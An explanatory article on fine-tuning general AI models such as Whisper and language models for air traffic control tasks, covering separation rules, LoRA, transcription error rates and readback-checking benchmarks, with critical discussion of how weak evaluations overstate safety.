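# Fine-tuning general AI models for air traffic control and other specialised tasks, and validating them for safety

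## Air traffic control, general AI models and fine-tuning

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft from colliding and keep traffic moving. They work on the ground, using radar and flight data on screens, and communicate with pilots mostly by radio. Researchers have been adapting general AI models, mainly large language models, to transcribe what controllers and pilots say, compare pilots' replies with the instructions, read procedure documents and, in simulators, choose manoeuvres that keep aircraft apart. Their usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Most of the published experiments use recorded speech, archived documents or simulated traffic, so a system that does well in them would still need more work before controllers could rely on it.

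### What a controller does

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation in the United States and runs the country's air traffic control. According to the FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control*, part of its standing order to controllers, the system's primary purpose is to prevent collisions. Controllers must put separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts ahead of all other duties.

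Separation is the minimum distance required between aircraft. For aircraft on radar, the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* typically requires 3 nautical miles near airports and 5 en route. Exceptions include 2.5 miles on some final approaches, 8 miles for a small aircraft in the wake of one of the largest, and 10 miles at or above about 60,000 feet. Aircraft closer together than this must be separated vertically. The FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* generally requires 1,000 feet of vertical separation up to about 41,000 feet and 2,000 feet above that. Even 5 nautical miles apart, two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each would meet in about 19 seconds.

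A controller keeps aircraft apart by issuing instructions and clearances. The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026) defines a clearance as an authorisation to proceed under specified traffic conditions, given to prevent collisions between known aircraft. The pilot may deviate from it only in an emergency or after obtaining an amended clearance. The pilot still has final authority over the aircraft, and must request an amendment if the clearance would endanger it.

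Pilots commonly repeat an instruction aloud, which is called a readback. The radio rules in the FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control* require the controller to ensure that every item in the readback is correct. If a controller assigns 10,000 feet and the pilot replies "one one thousand" (11,000), the controller has a few seconds to notice the error. The rules also set how people say numbers on the radio, in most cases digit by digit. A heading of 30 degrees is "heading zero three zero", and 9 is "niner".

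When an aircraft is about to leave one controller's airspace for another's, the first controller hands it off to the next. Before doing so, the controller must eliminate any potential conflict between that aircraft and other traffic they are responsible for. They normally tell the pilot to switch to the next controller's radio frequency before the aircraft crosses the boundary.

Traffic flow management works on a longer timescale. According to the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*, its purpose is to balance demand with capacity. If a storm halves the number of landings an airport can accept, managers can start a ground delay programme. They assign each inbound flight an arrival slot, subtract the estimated flying time to get a departure time, and hold the aircraft at its departure airport until then. A poor decision causes needless delay or puts too many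 aircraft in one piece of airspace. Controllers still have to separate whatever traffic arrives, so they have a chance to keep a flow manager's mistake from endangering anyone. When a controller makes a mistake, the pilot and the onboard collision-avoidance equipment may be the only remaining safeguards.

### Foundation models, prompting and retrieval

The general models discussed here are foundation models, a term that *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. One kind, the large language model, takes in text divided into short pieces called tokens and produces a probability for each possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The base model is the foundation model before the adaptation under discussion.

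Prompting is the simplest way to adapt a general AI model. The user writes instructions, and perhaps some worked examples, into the model's input without changing its weights. Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, which covers airports that have no controller, where pilots announce their own positions. They gave six unmodified models a weather report and a transcript of the radio calls, with zero, three or six examples, and had each model label the situation as nominal or dangerous. On 94 synthetic scenarios, the models typically scored above 0.85 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The method is intended for review after the flight, when a wrong label would waste some of an analyst's time.

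Prompts can also constrain a model more tightly. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, wrote five increasingly restrictive prompts for a model that played the controller against the fixed transcript of a pilot on a real flight over San Francisco Bay. The common complaint about prompting is inconsistency. Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, give this as a reason for fine-tuning instead, because small changes in a prompt's wording can change the answer, which is hard to accept when the answer directs an aircraft.

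In retrieval, a search program finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt for it to answer from. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation of UAS Mission Safety Procedures* (Kothari, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to safety procedures for drones. Retrieval suits rules that change, because replacing a file in a document store is much easier than removing an old rule from a model's weights. The publication schedule in the FAA's *Section 1. Introduction*, for example, lists revisions to the controllers' order taking effect in February and August 2025 and in January and July 2026, with a new edition due on 24 December 2026. The system can still give a wrong answer if the search returns the wrong passage or the model misreads the right one.

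### Fine-tuning by example and by reward

Fine-tuning changes the weights. In its supervised form, the developer collects pairs, each made of an input x and the answer y that the model ought to give. The training program computes p(y | x), the probability that the model currently assigns to that answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −E[log p(y | x)]

where E is the average over the dataset. With natural logarithms, an answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 contributes about 0.1 to the average, and one at 0.01 contributes 4.6. Training therefore works hardest on the answers that the model would rarely have produced.

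Sharifi and colleagues used this loss to teach a model to steer small drones in a simulator. Each x described a drone's speed and its nearest traffic in words. Hand-written if–then rules chose each y from three actions (accelerate, hold, decelerate). A model that scored perfectly on this data would have copied the rules, including any mistakes in them. The loss measures agreement with the labels and gives no extra weight to the most important ones. When an answer has several tokens, the program adds up their log-probabilities, so a wrong digit in an altitude adds no more to the loss than an equally improbable slip in a greeting.

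Reinforcement learning uses a score in place of a model answer. The developer writes a reward function R(x, y), the model produces answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the variant that Sharifi and colleagues tried, group-relative policy optimisation, the model gives K different answers to the same input, and the program compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage of answer k = R(x, yₖ) − (1/K) Σⱼ R(x, yⱼ)

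Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25. The update makes the successful answer more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how much a single step can change the model. If all four answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that input.

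Training with a reward is useful when scoring an outcome is easier than writing the ideal answer, for example when a simulator can check whether two aircraft stayed far enough apart. The hard part is then designing the reward. A reward based only on loss of separation would favour a model that slows every aircraft drastically, so the designer has to anticipate this and penalise delay as well.

### Low-rank adaptation

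Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and each new task then needs its own full copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the cheaper method that much of the aviation work now uses, low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which multiplies the numbers passing through a layer. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and trains a correction to it:

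W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is a d × r matrix and A is r × k. The developer picks a small rank r, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model.

The saving comes from the shapes. LoRA trains r × (inputs + outputs) numbers for each matrix, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. Take a square matrix of 3,584 × 3,584, a size that occurs in models of about seven billion weights, and a rank of 8:

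- the full matrix holds 3,584 × 3,584 = 12,845,056 numbers
- B and A together hold 8 × (3,584 + 3,584) = 57,344 numbers
- the trained share is 57,344 / 12,845,056, or about 0.45%

Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file for each adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so an organisation could store a hundred of them alongside a single copy of the base model. Quality matched or beat full fine-tuning in most of their comparisons. Developers can add BA into W after training, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. The method has made fine-tuning practical for small groups. Sharifi and colleagues, using rank 8 and an α of 32, ran their supervised training in about six hours on two gaming graphics cards.

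The 0.45% refers to how many numbers training adjusts, not how much the model has changed. The product BA is a full 3,584 × 3,584 matrix, generally with no zeros, so W′ can differ from W in every entry. The correction also acts on every input, including inputs unlike the training data. Test results for the base model therefore do not carry over to the adapted one, and the tests have to be repeated.

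### What specialists gain, and what they still lack

The most obvious reason to fine-tune a general model for air traffic control is to teach it the phraseology. Controllers and pilots speak over noisy radio in a clipped, coded English full of call signs, waypoint names and digits, which is rare in ordinary text and speech. Another reason is to teach it an output format. Software that receives the model's answer may accept only "accelerate", "hold" or "decelerate", or a command with fixed fields for call sign, action and value, and then it can't use a paragraph of prose. A few thousand examples in the right format can teach a model to follow it more reliably than instructions in a prompt.

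Model size and speed also affect whether fine-tuning is worthwhile. An air navigation service provider, the organisation that runs air traffic control in a region, may want a model small enough for its own computers, so that recordings stay in the building and no supplier can suddenly change the model. Small models often need fine-tuning. Mekerishvili (2025), in *Structured Command Extraction from Air Traffic Control Communications Using Large Language Models*, compared a prompted model of 70 billion weights with one of 4 billion. The large model did well without fine-tuning, while the small one began weaker and improved notably after training on a small sample. The case for fine-tuning therefore rests partly on the need for small models, and is weaker where a provider can run a large one fast enough. Speed is a demanding requirement. The seven-billion-weight base model that Sharifi and colleagues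 started from took about 0.2 seconds to produce a short answer for one drone, and the time grew in proportion to the number of drones.

A fine-tuned model still needs current information in its input, such as aircraft positions and that morning's temporary restrictions. It also remains sensitive to wording. Sharifi and colleagues warn that a prompt laid out differently from the training prompts can make the model partly revert to its earlier behaviour. Fine-tuning also depends on labelled examples, which are scarce in this field. Kathleen Ge and William Coupe, in an abstract among NASA's *Digital Information Platform Technical Papers*, describe supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as costly and hard to scale in aviation for that reason.

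The largest gap is evidence of how often the model will be wrong in a busy sector with poor radio reception. A falling loss shows only that the model fits its training data better, and more training does not measure that error rate.

### A document task: NASA and the letters of agreement

An early NASA experiment shows what fine-tuning can improve and what it leaves unsolved, in a setting where mistakes do little harm. Neighbouring air traffic facilities write down their joint procedures in letters of agreement, such as the altitude at which one will hand over arriving flights to the other. *Digitizing Named Entities Found Within Letters of Agreement* (Clarke, Nielsen and colleagues, 2023) explains that these letters contain constraints on a flight's path. The constraints are written as prose in thousands of PDF files, and NASA wanted them in a form that software could use. It had already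 built tools to extract them, described in *Natural Language Understanding and Extraction of Flight Constraints* (Clarke, Zhu and colleagues).

Nielsen, Clarke and Kalyanam (2024), in *Towards an Aviation Large Language Model by Fine-tuning and Evaluating Transformers*, asked whether further training would help a general model find the lines that contain a constraint, which is one step in that process. They collected 7,497 letters and continued training RoBERTa, a language model that is small and old by present standards, on them. The training needed no labels because the model learned by filling in the 15% of tokens hidden in each passage, which exposed it to the vocabulary of the letters.

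For the test, experts labelled a separate set of 493 letters from the Dallas–Fort Worth en route centre as civil (signed only by public bodies such as the FAA) or not. They also labelled 499 lines from the civil letters as stating a constraint or not. RoBERTa turned each letter or line into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical classifier learned to predict its label from them. Accuracy was 0.82 on both tasks with the unadapted model. The best adapted models reached 0.86 on letters and 0.94 on lines.

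Those gains rest on very few cases. Nielsen and colleagues kept a tenth of each labelled set for testing, about 50 documents and 50 lines, so each item changes the score by about two percentage points. The improvement amounts to two more correct answers on documents and six on lines. The team found no clear single cause for that model's lead on lines over two other adapted versions, which both scored 0.88. A classifier that labelled every line as having no constraint would have scored about 0.74, because roughly three quarters of the lines contain none. The team also tried 25 combinations of training settings on each of two collections of letters and chose the best by their scores on these same tasks, which tends to overstate how well the chosen models perform. Some of the other combinations did worse than the unadapted RoBERTa.

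The study suggests that extra training on aviation documents can help, but only a test on the actual task will show whether it has. This evidence may be enough to justify using the model to sort letters that a person will read anyway. Using its output in flight-planning software without human review would first require a far larger test on letters from other centres and a count of the constraints the model missed.

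### Evidence, and what happens when the model is wrong

Engineers and regulators divide that further work into verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements. Validation checks that the requirements and the finished system are right for the real use, so a system can pass verification completely and still fail validation. For example, a tool that alerts a controller to a wrong readback might be required to flag 95% of altitude errors within two seconds. Engineers would verify the tool by running it on a thousand recorded errors and timing the alerts. To validate it, they would check whether 95% is the right figure, whether the recordings include the accents and radio noise of the sector where it will be used, and whether a busy controller acts on the alerts or learns to ignore them.

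Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product or an organisation meets the rules; "approval" is a broader term. Assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence in a system's safety, and aviation regulators demand more of it where a failure would do more harm. Benchmarks supply a small part of that evidence. In September 2025 the FAA and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, introduced a set of aerospace tasks for testing language models, and MITRE (2025) called it imperative to evaluate such models thoroughly before building them into systems. A high score on these tasks would be a reason to then test the model in its intended setting.

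How much evidence is needed depends on the harm a wrong answer could cause. The uses researchers have proposed for adapted models can be roughly ranked from least to most dangerous.

| Use | What a wrong output does | What can still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | Someone reads the wrong passage or misses the right one | The reader can open the original, usually with time to spare |
| Transcription | A screen or a record shows the wrong words | The controller and the pilot heard the call themselves |
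| Readback alerts | The tool misses an error or raises a false alarm | The controller is still listening, with seconds to act |
| Advice on manoeuvres | A controller may pass a bad instruction to a pilot | The controller's own judgement, often under time pressure |
| Direct instructions | An aircraft turns, climbs or descends when it should not | The pilot, and collision-avoidance equipment on board |

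The table ranks uses, and the same model can move to a riskier use without any change to its weights. A transcription model that produces archive records sits near the top of the table, but if its text is fed to a readback alert, a misheard digit can cause a missed warning. The safeguards in the right-hand column can also weaken over time. A missed alert leaves the controller no worse off than before the tool existed, provided that the controller still listens as carefully, and people who have worked for months with a tool that is nearly always right may not. In the last row, the pilot has the authority to refuse an instruction but often knows less than the controller about the surrounding traffic, so the pilot will probably read back and promptly follow a wrong turn instruction that sounds routine.

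## Speech recognition fine-tuned on controller radio

Transcription is the most developed of these uses, and most recent work on it starts from Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of varied audio. Fine-tuning Whisper on an hour or two of controller radio is enough to greatly improve its transcripts. The improvement is largest on recordings that resemble the fine-tuning data. It can be smaller on recordings from elsewhere, and fine-tuning can even make those transcripts worse.

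### Why radio calls are hard to transcribe

Controllers speak quickly over a narrow radio channel that adds static and interference. In *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025) also list echoes of the controller's own transmission, and warn that noise-removal software can make recognition worse. Whisper sometimes produces words when nobody is talking, so in *ASTRA*, Chew, Wu and colleagues (2026) trimmed the silence from each clip before transcribing it.

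Accents vary between aircraft on the same frequency. Van Doorn (2023), in *Applying Large-Scale Weakly Supervised Automatic Speech Recognition to Air Traffic Control*, quotes an airline captain on how pilots cope: "I speak 25 different versions of English." The vocabulary is also unusual. Waypoints have invented names such as RAVLO and OMELO, and callsigns combine an airline's radio name with digits and letters. In ordinary speech, context often clarifies an unclear word, but nothing in "descend flight level seven zero" rules out "nine zero". In *ATCCaps* (2026), many of the errors that remained after fine-tuning involved long callsigns and place names.

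### How word error rate works

Researchers usually score transcripts by word error rate (WER). A program lines up the model's transcript with a human one and counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I. If the human transcript has N words, then

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a controller says "KLM six eight one descend flight level seven zero", which is nine words, and the model produces "KLM six eight one descend to flight level nine zero". The model has made one insertion ("to") and one substitution ("nine" for "seven"), so the WER is 2/9, or 22%. Each counts as one error, although the extra "to" is harmless and the wrong digit changes the altitude by 2,000 feet. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. Chew and colleagues measured 107.8% for a small, unadapted Whisper model on Singaporean controllers' speech.

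Formatting can badly distort the WER. If the model writes "KLM 681, descend FL70.", a controller would call the transcript perfect, but a literal word-by-word comparison with the reference transcript gives two substitutions and five deletions, a WER of 78%. Researchers therefore normalise both texts first, for instance by removing punctuation and splitting 681 into 6 8 1. Van Doorn found that normalisation alone cut unadapted Whisper's WER on one test set from 79% to 18%. Without normalisation, part of the gain from fine-tuning may only reflect the model learning how the transcribers write numbers.

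### The ATCO2 and ATCOSIM results

Van Doorn, a master's student at TU Delft, fine-tuned Whisper Large v2 on two public collections of controller speech, ATCO2 and ATCOSIM. In these 2023 results, the best model had a word error rate (WER) of 13.5% on ATCO2, compared with 24.0% for Whisper without fine-tuning, and 1.17% on ATCOSIM, compared with 16.7%. The same model scored 13.5% and 1.17%, so the gap between those two figures comes from the recordings.

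ATCO2 contains real radio traffic, mostly from around Europe. Volunteers recorded pilots and controllers with simple antennas, and the free portion that van Doorn used lasts 1.1 hours. ATCOSIM has about ten hours of speech from ten controllers working in a simulator in France. It includes no pilots, and its sound is much cleaner because microphones recorded the controllers directly. The training data contained 8.4 hours of ATCOSIM and 0.9 hours of ATCO2.

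Van Doorn's random split of the clips also improved the ATCOSIM score, because it put the same ten voices into both training and testing. When van Doorn kept two speakers out of training, the WER on those two was 3.88%, more than three times as high as with the random split. The higher figure is a better estimate of the WER for a new controller using the same simulator.

The ATCO2 score comes from only 113 clips, about 14 minutes of audio. Van Doorn also used those clips to monitor training, and reported the best of four combinations of prompting and normalisation, so the score is probably slightly too favourable. Even at face value, a 13.5% word error rate is high. If errors were independent, only about 23% of ten-word calls would be transcribed without a mistake. Real errors cluster, so the true share is likely to be higher.

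A third test, closer to real use, drew on a week of tower recordings from October 2022 supplied by an air navigation service provider. Van Doorn transcribed three hours of them. Training on 2 hours and 23 minutes of these cut the WER on the remainder from 32.0% to 13.3%, a relative reduction of 59% (rounded to "up to 60%" in the thesis). Van Doorn had rejected clips with too much noise or too much speech in other languages, so live transmissions would probably be harder to transcribe.

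### Results on American recordings

Mirzaei, Arzate and Vijay (2025), in *Enhancing Aviation Communication Transcription*, reported a much lower average WER of 3.86% on real radio. They applied LoRA to distil-Whisper, a compressed version of Whisper that has about half the weights and runs nearly six times as fast. Their data came from a corpus published in 1994, containing about 70 hours of radio between controllers and pilots near Dallas–Fort Worth, Boston and Washington National airports.

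They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing 29,091 clips into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part had served as the test. This makes the result less dependent on a single lucky split. In an early round with identical settings, four of the parts gave word error rates (WERs) between 3.2% and 5.1%, and the other gave 11.3%. Changing the settings had an even larger effect. Doubling LoRA's scaling constant α from 256 to 512 raised the average WER from 3.86% to 22% at one rank and 38% at another.

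Cross-validation can't show how well the model would work at a fourth airport, because all five parts of the data come from the same three airports. Mirzaei and colleagues don't describe keeping each controller's calls within a single part, so the training and test clips probably share voices, as in van Doorn's random split. They also removed lines that transcribers had marked unintelligible, and chose their settings using scores on the same five parts. They see potential for use in the cockpit, but the model would first have to be tested on other recordings, which they leave to future work.

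In the Rowan University thesis *When Words Fail*, Maaz (2025) adapted Whisper using a public benchmark and FAA recordings, and reported that word error rate (WER) fell from 55.2% to 6.8%. Conventional fine-tuning improved accuracy on aviation speech, while LoRA preserved more of the model's ability with conversational English, which matters when a pilot in trouble describes the problem in plain words instead of standard phrases. Maaz also proposed weighting errors by their operational effect, because WER alone does not show which errors affect safety.

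### Moving a model to another region

Van Doorn ran most of the adapted models on the other collections too. The table gives the lowest WER measured in 2023 for each combination of model and collection.

| Whisper Large v2 trained further on | ATCO2 | ATCOSIM | Provider's tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unadapted) | 24.0% | 16.7% | 32.0% |
| ATCO2 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 26.5% |
| ATCOSIM | 34.3% | 1.2% | 51.7% |
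| ATCO2 and ATCOSIM | 13.5% | 1.2% | 22.9% |
| Provider's tower | not reported | not reported | 13.3% |

The model trained only on ATCOSIM was nearly perfect on ATCOSIM and worse than unadapted Whisper everywhere else. On tower audio it made more than one error for every two words. Training on eight hours of clean speech from a few people had apparently made Whisper less tolerant of noise and unfamiliar voices. Training on less than an hour of ATCO2 improved results on tower audio, probably because the ATCO2 recordings are noisy and varied.

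Wee and colleagues, who work for Singapore's air force, made a similar comparison across continents in 2025. They trained Whisper Small on 37 hours of Southeast Asian controller speech, and it had an error rate of 9.8% on held-out local recordings. Its error rate was 57% on ATCO2 and 51% on ATCOSIM. A larger Whisper model that van Doorn had trained on ATCO2 had an error rate of 55% on the Southeast Asian speech.

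Formatting probably inflates these cross-region figures. Wee and colleagues measured 46% for van Doorn's ATCO2-trained model on ATCOSIM. Van Doorn, using a slightly older version of Whisper, measured 48% without normalisation and 16% with it. The table shows that a change of region can make transcription much less accurate, but the Singapore numbers don't reliably show by how much.

Training a model on the local accent does not by itself make it accurate on controller speech. In 2026, Chew and colleagues, from the same air force, tested MERaLiON, a model trained on Singaporean speech. Its WER was 19% on general Singaporean English and 74% on Singaporean controllers, although formatting may again explain part of the difference. Their own adapted system did better on the controllers than any other they tried, but the size of its advantage is unclear because the paper gives the system's WER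 as 23.45% in the abstract and 14.45% in the results table.

Synthetic speech can supplement scarce recordings, but its benefit is limited. Bagat, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition*, started from Whisper Small, which had a WER of 63.3% on a four-hour set of ATCO2 recordings. Training on 72 minutes of real radio reduced the WER to 22.7%. Adding synthetic speech with a range of foreign accents reduced it to 21.6%, about one error fewer per hundred words. Adding speech converted to a native English accent instead raised it to 25.9%. In a trial with computer-generated speech alone, imitating the radio channel by filtering the sound and adding real background noise cut the WER from 53.9% to 33.8%.

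Speech recognition for air traffic control already depended on place before Whisper. *Speech recognition technology for air traffic controllers* (2018) describes MALORCA, a European project that tried to automate the costly re-adaptation of speech recognition to each approach area, using data from Prague and Vienna. *ATCCaps* (2026) still found a difference between datasets, with one adapted Whisper model having a WER of 14.9% on the new dataset and 20.0% on an older Czech one. A provider considering such a model therefore has to test it on its own frequencies and receivers, with speakers who are not in the training data. It would have to test again after changing its radios or renaming its waypoints.

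### From transcript to command

Software that acts on a radio call needs the call's content in fixed fields, and a transcription error can corrupt any of them. Mekerishvili measured this effect in 2025 on about 500 controller calls from a Dutch research simulator. Whisper transcribed the calls, and the study's large model, Meta's Llama 3.3, then extracted the callsign, command, value, unit and any conditions. The study adapted Llama only with a prompt containing five worked examples and, in most runs, a list of callsigns in the area.

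The study's measure, micro-F1, pools the results for all the fields:

micro-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct fields, FP is the number of wrong or invented fields, and FN is the number of missing or wrong fields. A wrong altitude therefore counts in both FP and FN.

Llama scored 0.95 on human transcripts and 0.86 on transcripts from a fine-tuned Whisper with a word error rate (WER) of 14.6%. Mekerishvili assigned these scores by hand and accepted equivalent wordings, such as "climb" for "climb to". With exact matching, the scores were 0.91 and 0.81. On transcripts from Whisper without fine-tuning, which had a WER of 34.8%, the exact-match score was about 0.7.

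Some small transcription errors had large effects. In one call, Whisper turned "eight one november" into "eight two november", one wrong word out of eleven. Llama then assigned the climb instruction to EWG82N instead of KLM81N. EWG82N belonged to a different airline and was not on the list of nearby callsigns. In another call, "direct RAVLO" became "to the right hello", and the extracted command contained a right turn and no waypoint. Llama also made its own mistakes, such as changing the radio frequency 123.705 to 123.770 when given a correct human transcript. Checking each callsign and frequency against the valid ones would catch many of these errors, though not a wrong value that is itself valid.

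Region affected this chain's accuracy too. The training data for the fine-tuned Whisper included recordings from the Dutch provider, LVNL. The model's WER was 12.2% on the simulated LVNL sector and 17.2% on a sector run by the Maastricht centre, which handles upper airspace. Unadapted Whisper had a higher WER on the LVNL sector (40.7%) than on the Maastricht sector (28.3%).

Fine-tuning the study's small model, Google's Gemma 3, on about 350 labelled examples raised its exact-match micro-F1 on human transcripts from 0.70 to 0.81, still well short of Llama's 0.91. Gemma's score for identifying the type of command rose only from 0.80 to 0.84. Gemma is faster than Llama, which took roughly 3 to 4 seconds per call with the callsign list on two data-centre graphics cards. These scores don't show how well the fine-tuned Gemma would handle Whisper's errors.

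### Use in training and operations

Van Doorn wrote in 2023 that training simulators were the only part of air traffic control where speech recognition was in active use. In a simulator, it can assist or replace the people who play the pilots, and a mistake spoils an exercise without endangering anyone. The Singapore air force's ASTRA is one such simulator.

In Germany the technology has moved closer to operational use. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested it in summer 2022 in a simulator belonging to Fraport, which operates Frankfurt airport. According to DLR's *A mutual understanding*, the software cut controllers' typing by more than half. A related project, HAAWAII, used instructions that Icelandic and British controllers had given in live operations. In May 2024 DLR licensed its software to the company EML and called it ready for use in operations. The first planned users were Frankfurt's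 apron controllers, who direct aircraft near the parking stands, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management. Less typing is good evidence of a lower workload, but a safety case would also need to show how often controllers overlook wrong entries that the software has filled in.

China reported tests of a more ambitious system to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, in June 2026. ICAO's *A Safety Protection System Based on Speech Recognition* (2026) describes trials on more than 500 hours of controller recordings in Chinese, English and a mixture of the two. The system identified critical details such as callsigns and altitudes with 97% accuracy. In a separate test, it produced 492 valid alerts for 500 simulated readbacks, all of which contained errors. Because the test included no correct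 readbacks, it did not measure how often the system would give controllers false alerts.

American plans are mostly to use transcripts for records and on pilots' tablets. FedScoop's *MITRE researched air traffic language AI tool for FAA, documents show* reported in early 2024 that a MITRE transcription prototype was moving to the FAA for "potential operational implementation". In November 2026, according to AVweb's *ForeFlight to Add AI-Powered ATC Transcriptions*, the flight-app maker Jeppesen ForeFlight was testing ZEE, a model from Archer Aviation, on recorded radio. Archer trained ZEE on more than 100,000 hours of controller communications, but the companies had not released accuracy figures for the feature.

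Midwest Air Traffic Control Service, which runs more than 100 facilities in the United States and abroad, also plans to use ZEE. AVweb's *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology* reported in late 2026 that Midwest's staff would search transcripts for incident investigations, quality reviews and training material, with no rollout date yet. An investigator who doubts a transcript can replay the recording, but a call with a wrongly transcribed callsign may never appear in the search results.

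## Fine-tuned models that check instructions and readbacks

A tool that checks readbacks has to compare meanings, because a correct readback may share few words with the instruction, and a dangerous one may differ from it by a single digit. In *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues give the example of a controller who assigns the frequency "one one eight decimal seven zero zero" and a pilot who correctly answers "one eighteen seven".

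Fine-tuning makes small language models much better at this comparison, at least on test data. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models, which then correctly judged 93% to 95% of constructed readbacks. The models still rated some errors as less dangerous than they were, and one did so more often after fine-tuning.

### An earlier test on ground-control radio

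That study appeared in August. In May, much the same team had tested eleven models without fine-tuning. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested them on about 1,000 transmissions from ground control at Singapore's Changi airport. Each model had to name the type of action, such as holding or taxiing, and pick out details such as the callsign and taxiway. Five tower controllers from Beijing rated how serious it would be to miss each kind of detail, and the team turned their ratings into weights.

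The main score was the weighted share of critical details that the model recovered. Naming the wrong action reduced the score, or cut it to zero if the correct action was high-risk, such as holding. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.69. A stricter score gave credit only when the action and every critical detail were right, and GPT-5.1 had the highest result on that measure, at 0.42.

Those results came from human transcripts. When general-purpose speech recognisers supplied the text instead, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.45 to between 0.01 and 0.07, and it got no instruction completely right. A recogniser fine-tuned on air traffic control radio would probably do better. The August study used only text, so its results don't account for transcription errors.

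### 500 instructions and 1,000 readbacks

The August study has two tests. In the first, a model reads 500 controller utterances from public American and European recordings, and for each one it names the actions and labels the details. Five controllers wrote the reference answers. More than a third of the utterances contain several actions, and just over half contain a condition, such as "after passing RIVER", that limits when or how the pilot should act.

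In the second test, the model compares an instruction with a pilot's readback. It decides whether the readback is correct, names the type of error and rates its severity. The team made the 1,000 readbacks by altering correct ones, 100 of each of ten types. In the table, FL250 means flight level 250, or about 25,000 feet.

| Readback type | Example | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | "climb FL250" for "climb FL250" | Correct |
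| Harmless filler words | "uh, climb FL250" | Correct |
| Different number format | "two-fifty" for "two five zero" | Correct |
| Wrong speed or frequency | 120.72 for 120.27 | High |
| Missing speed or frequency | The pilot leaves out a speed limit | High |
| Missing condition | "climb FL250" for "climb FL250 before ALPHA" | High |
| Wrong altitude, heading or runway | FL350 for FL250 | Critical |
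| Missing altitude, heading or runway | "heading 270" for "climb FL250 heading 270" | Critical |
| Wrong callsign | BAW132 for BAW123 | Critical |
| Two or more critical errors | Wrong altitude and wrong runway | Extreme |

To decide which mistakes matter most, Chang and colleagues surveyed 40 controllers: 30 in China, five in Singapore and five in India. The controllers rated the severity of missing or misunderstanding each kind of detail from 0 to 10. Altitude and runway averaged 8.82, callsign 8.78, heading 7.15, conditions 5.10, frequency 3.90 and speed 2.55. The team grouped these averages into weights of 1 for altitude, runway and callsign, 0.8 for heading, 0.5 for conditions, and 0.4 for frequency and speed.

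The weights measure relative severity, not the probability of an accident. They also depend on whom the team asked and how. In May, the Beijing controllers' ratings gave conditions a weight of 0.95, perhaps because conditions on the ground include limits such as holding short of a runway. In August, the 40 controllers rated callsigns above headings when asked about kinds of detail, but when shown specific recognition errors, they rated a wrong heading (8.20) above a wrong callsign (7.20).

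### Why ordinary accuracy misleads

Researchers usually score this kind of labelling with F1, which counts every detail equally. A model that shortens "climb to FL350 after RIVER" to "climb to FL350" keeps most of its F1 score because most of the words match, but a pilot who followed the shortened version would start climbing too early.

A weighted average is an improvement. If mᵢ is 1 when the model gets detail i right and 0 when it doesn't, and wᵢ is the detail's weight, then

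weighted average = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The remaining problem is that several correct details can still make up for one critical mistake. Chang and colleagues therefore used a geometric score:

geometric score = exp( Σ wᵢ log(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

Here ε is 0.00001, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If the model misses the action altogether, the score for that action is zero.

Suppose an instruction has a callsign (weight 1), an altitude (1) and a condition (0.5), and the model gets only the altitude wrong. The weights add up to 2.5, so

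- the weighted average is (1 + 0 + 0.5) / 2.5 = 0.60
- the geometric score is exp((0 − 11.5 + 0) / 2.5) = exp(−4.6), or about 0.01

Claude Haiku 4.5 received these two scores for a real instruction to climb. It attached the first word of the callsign, Norshuttle, to the name of a waypoint, which left the instruction without a valid callsign. The answer's F1 score was 0.89.

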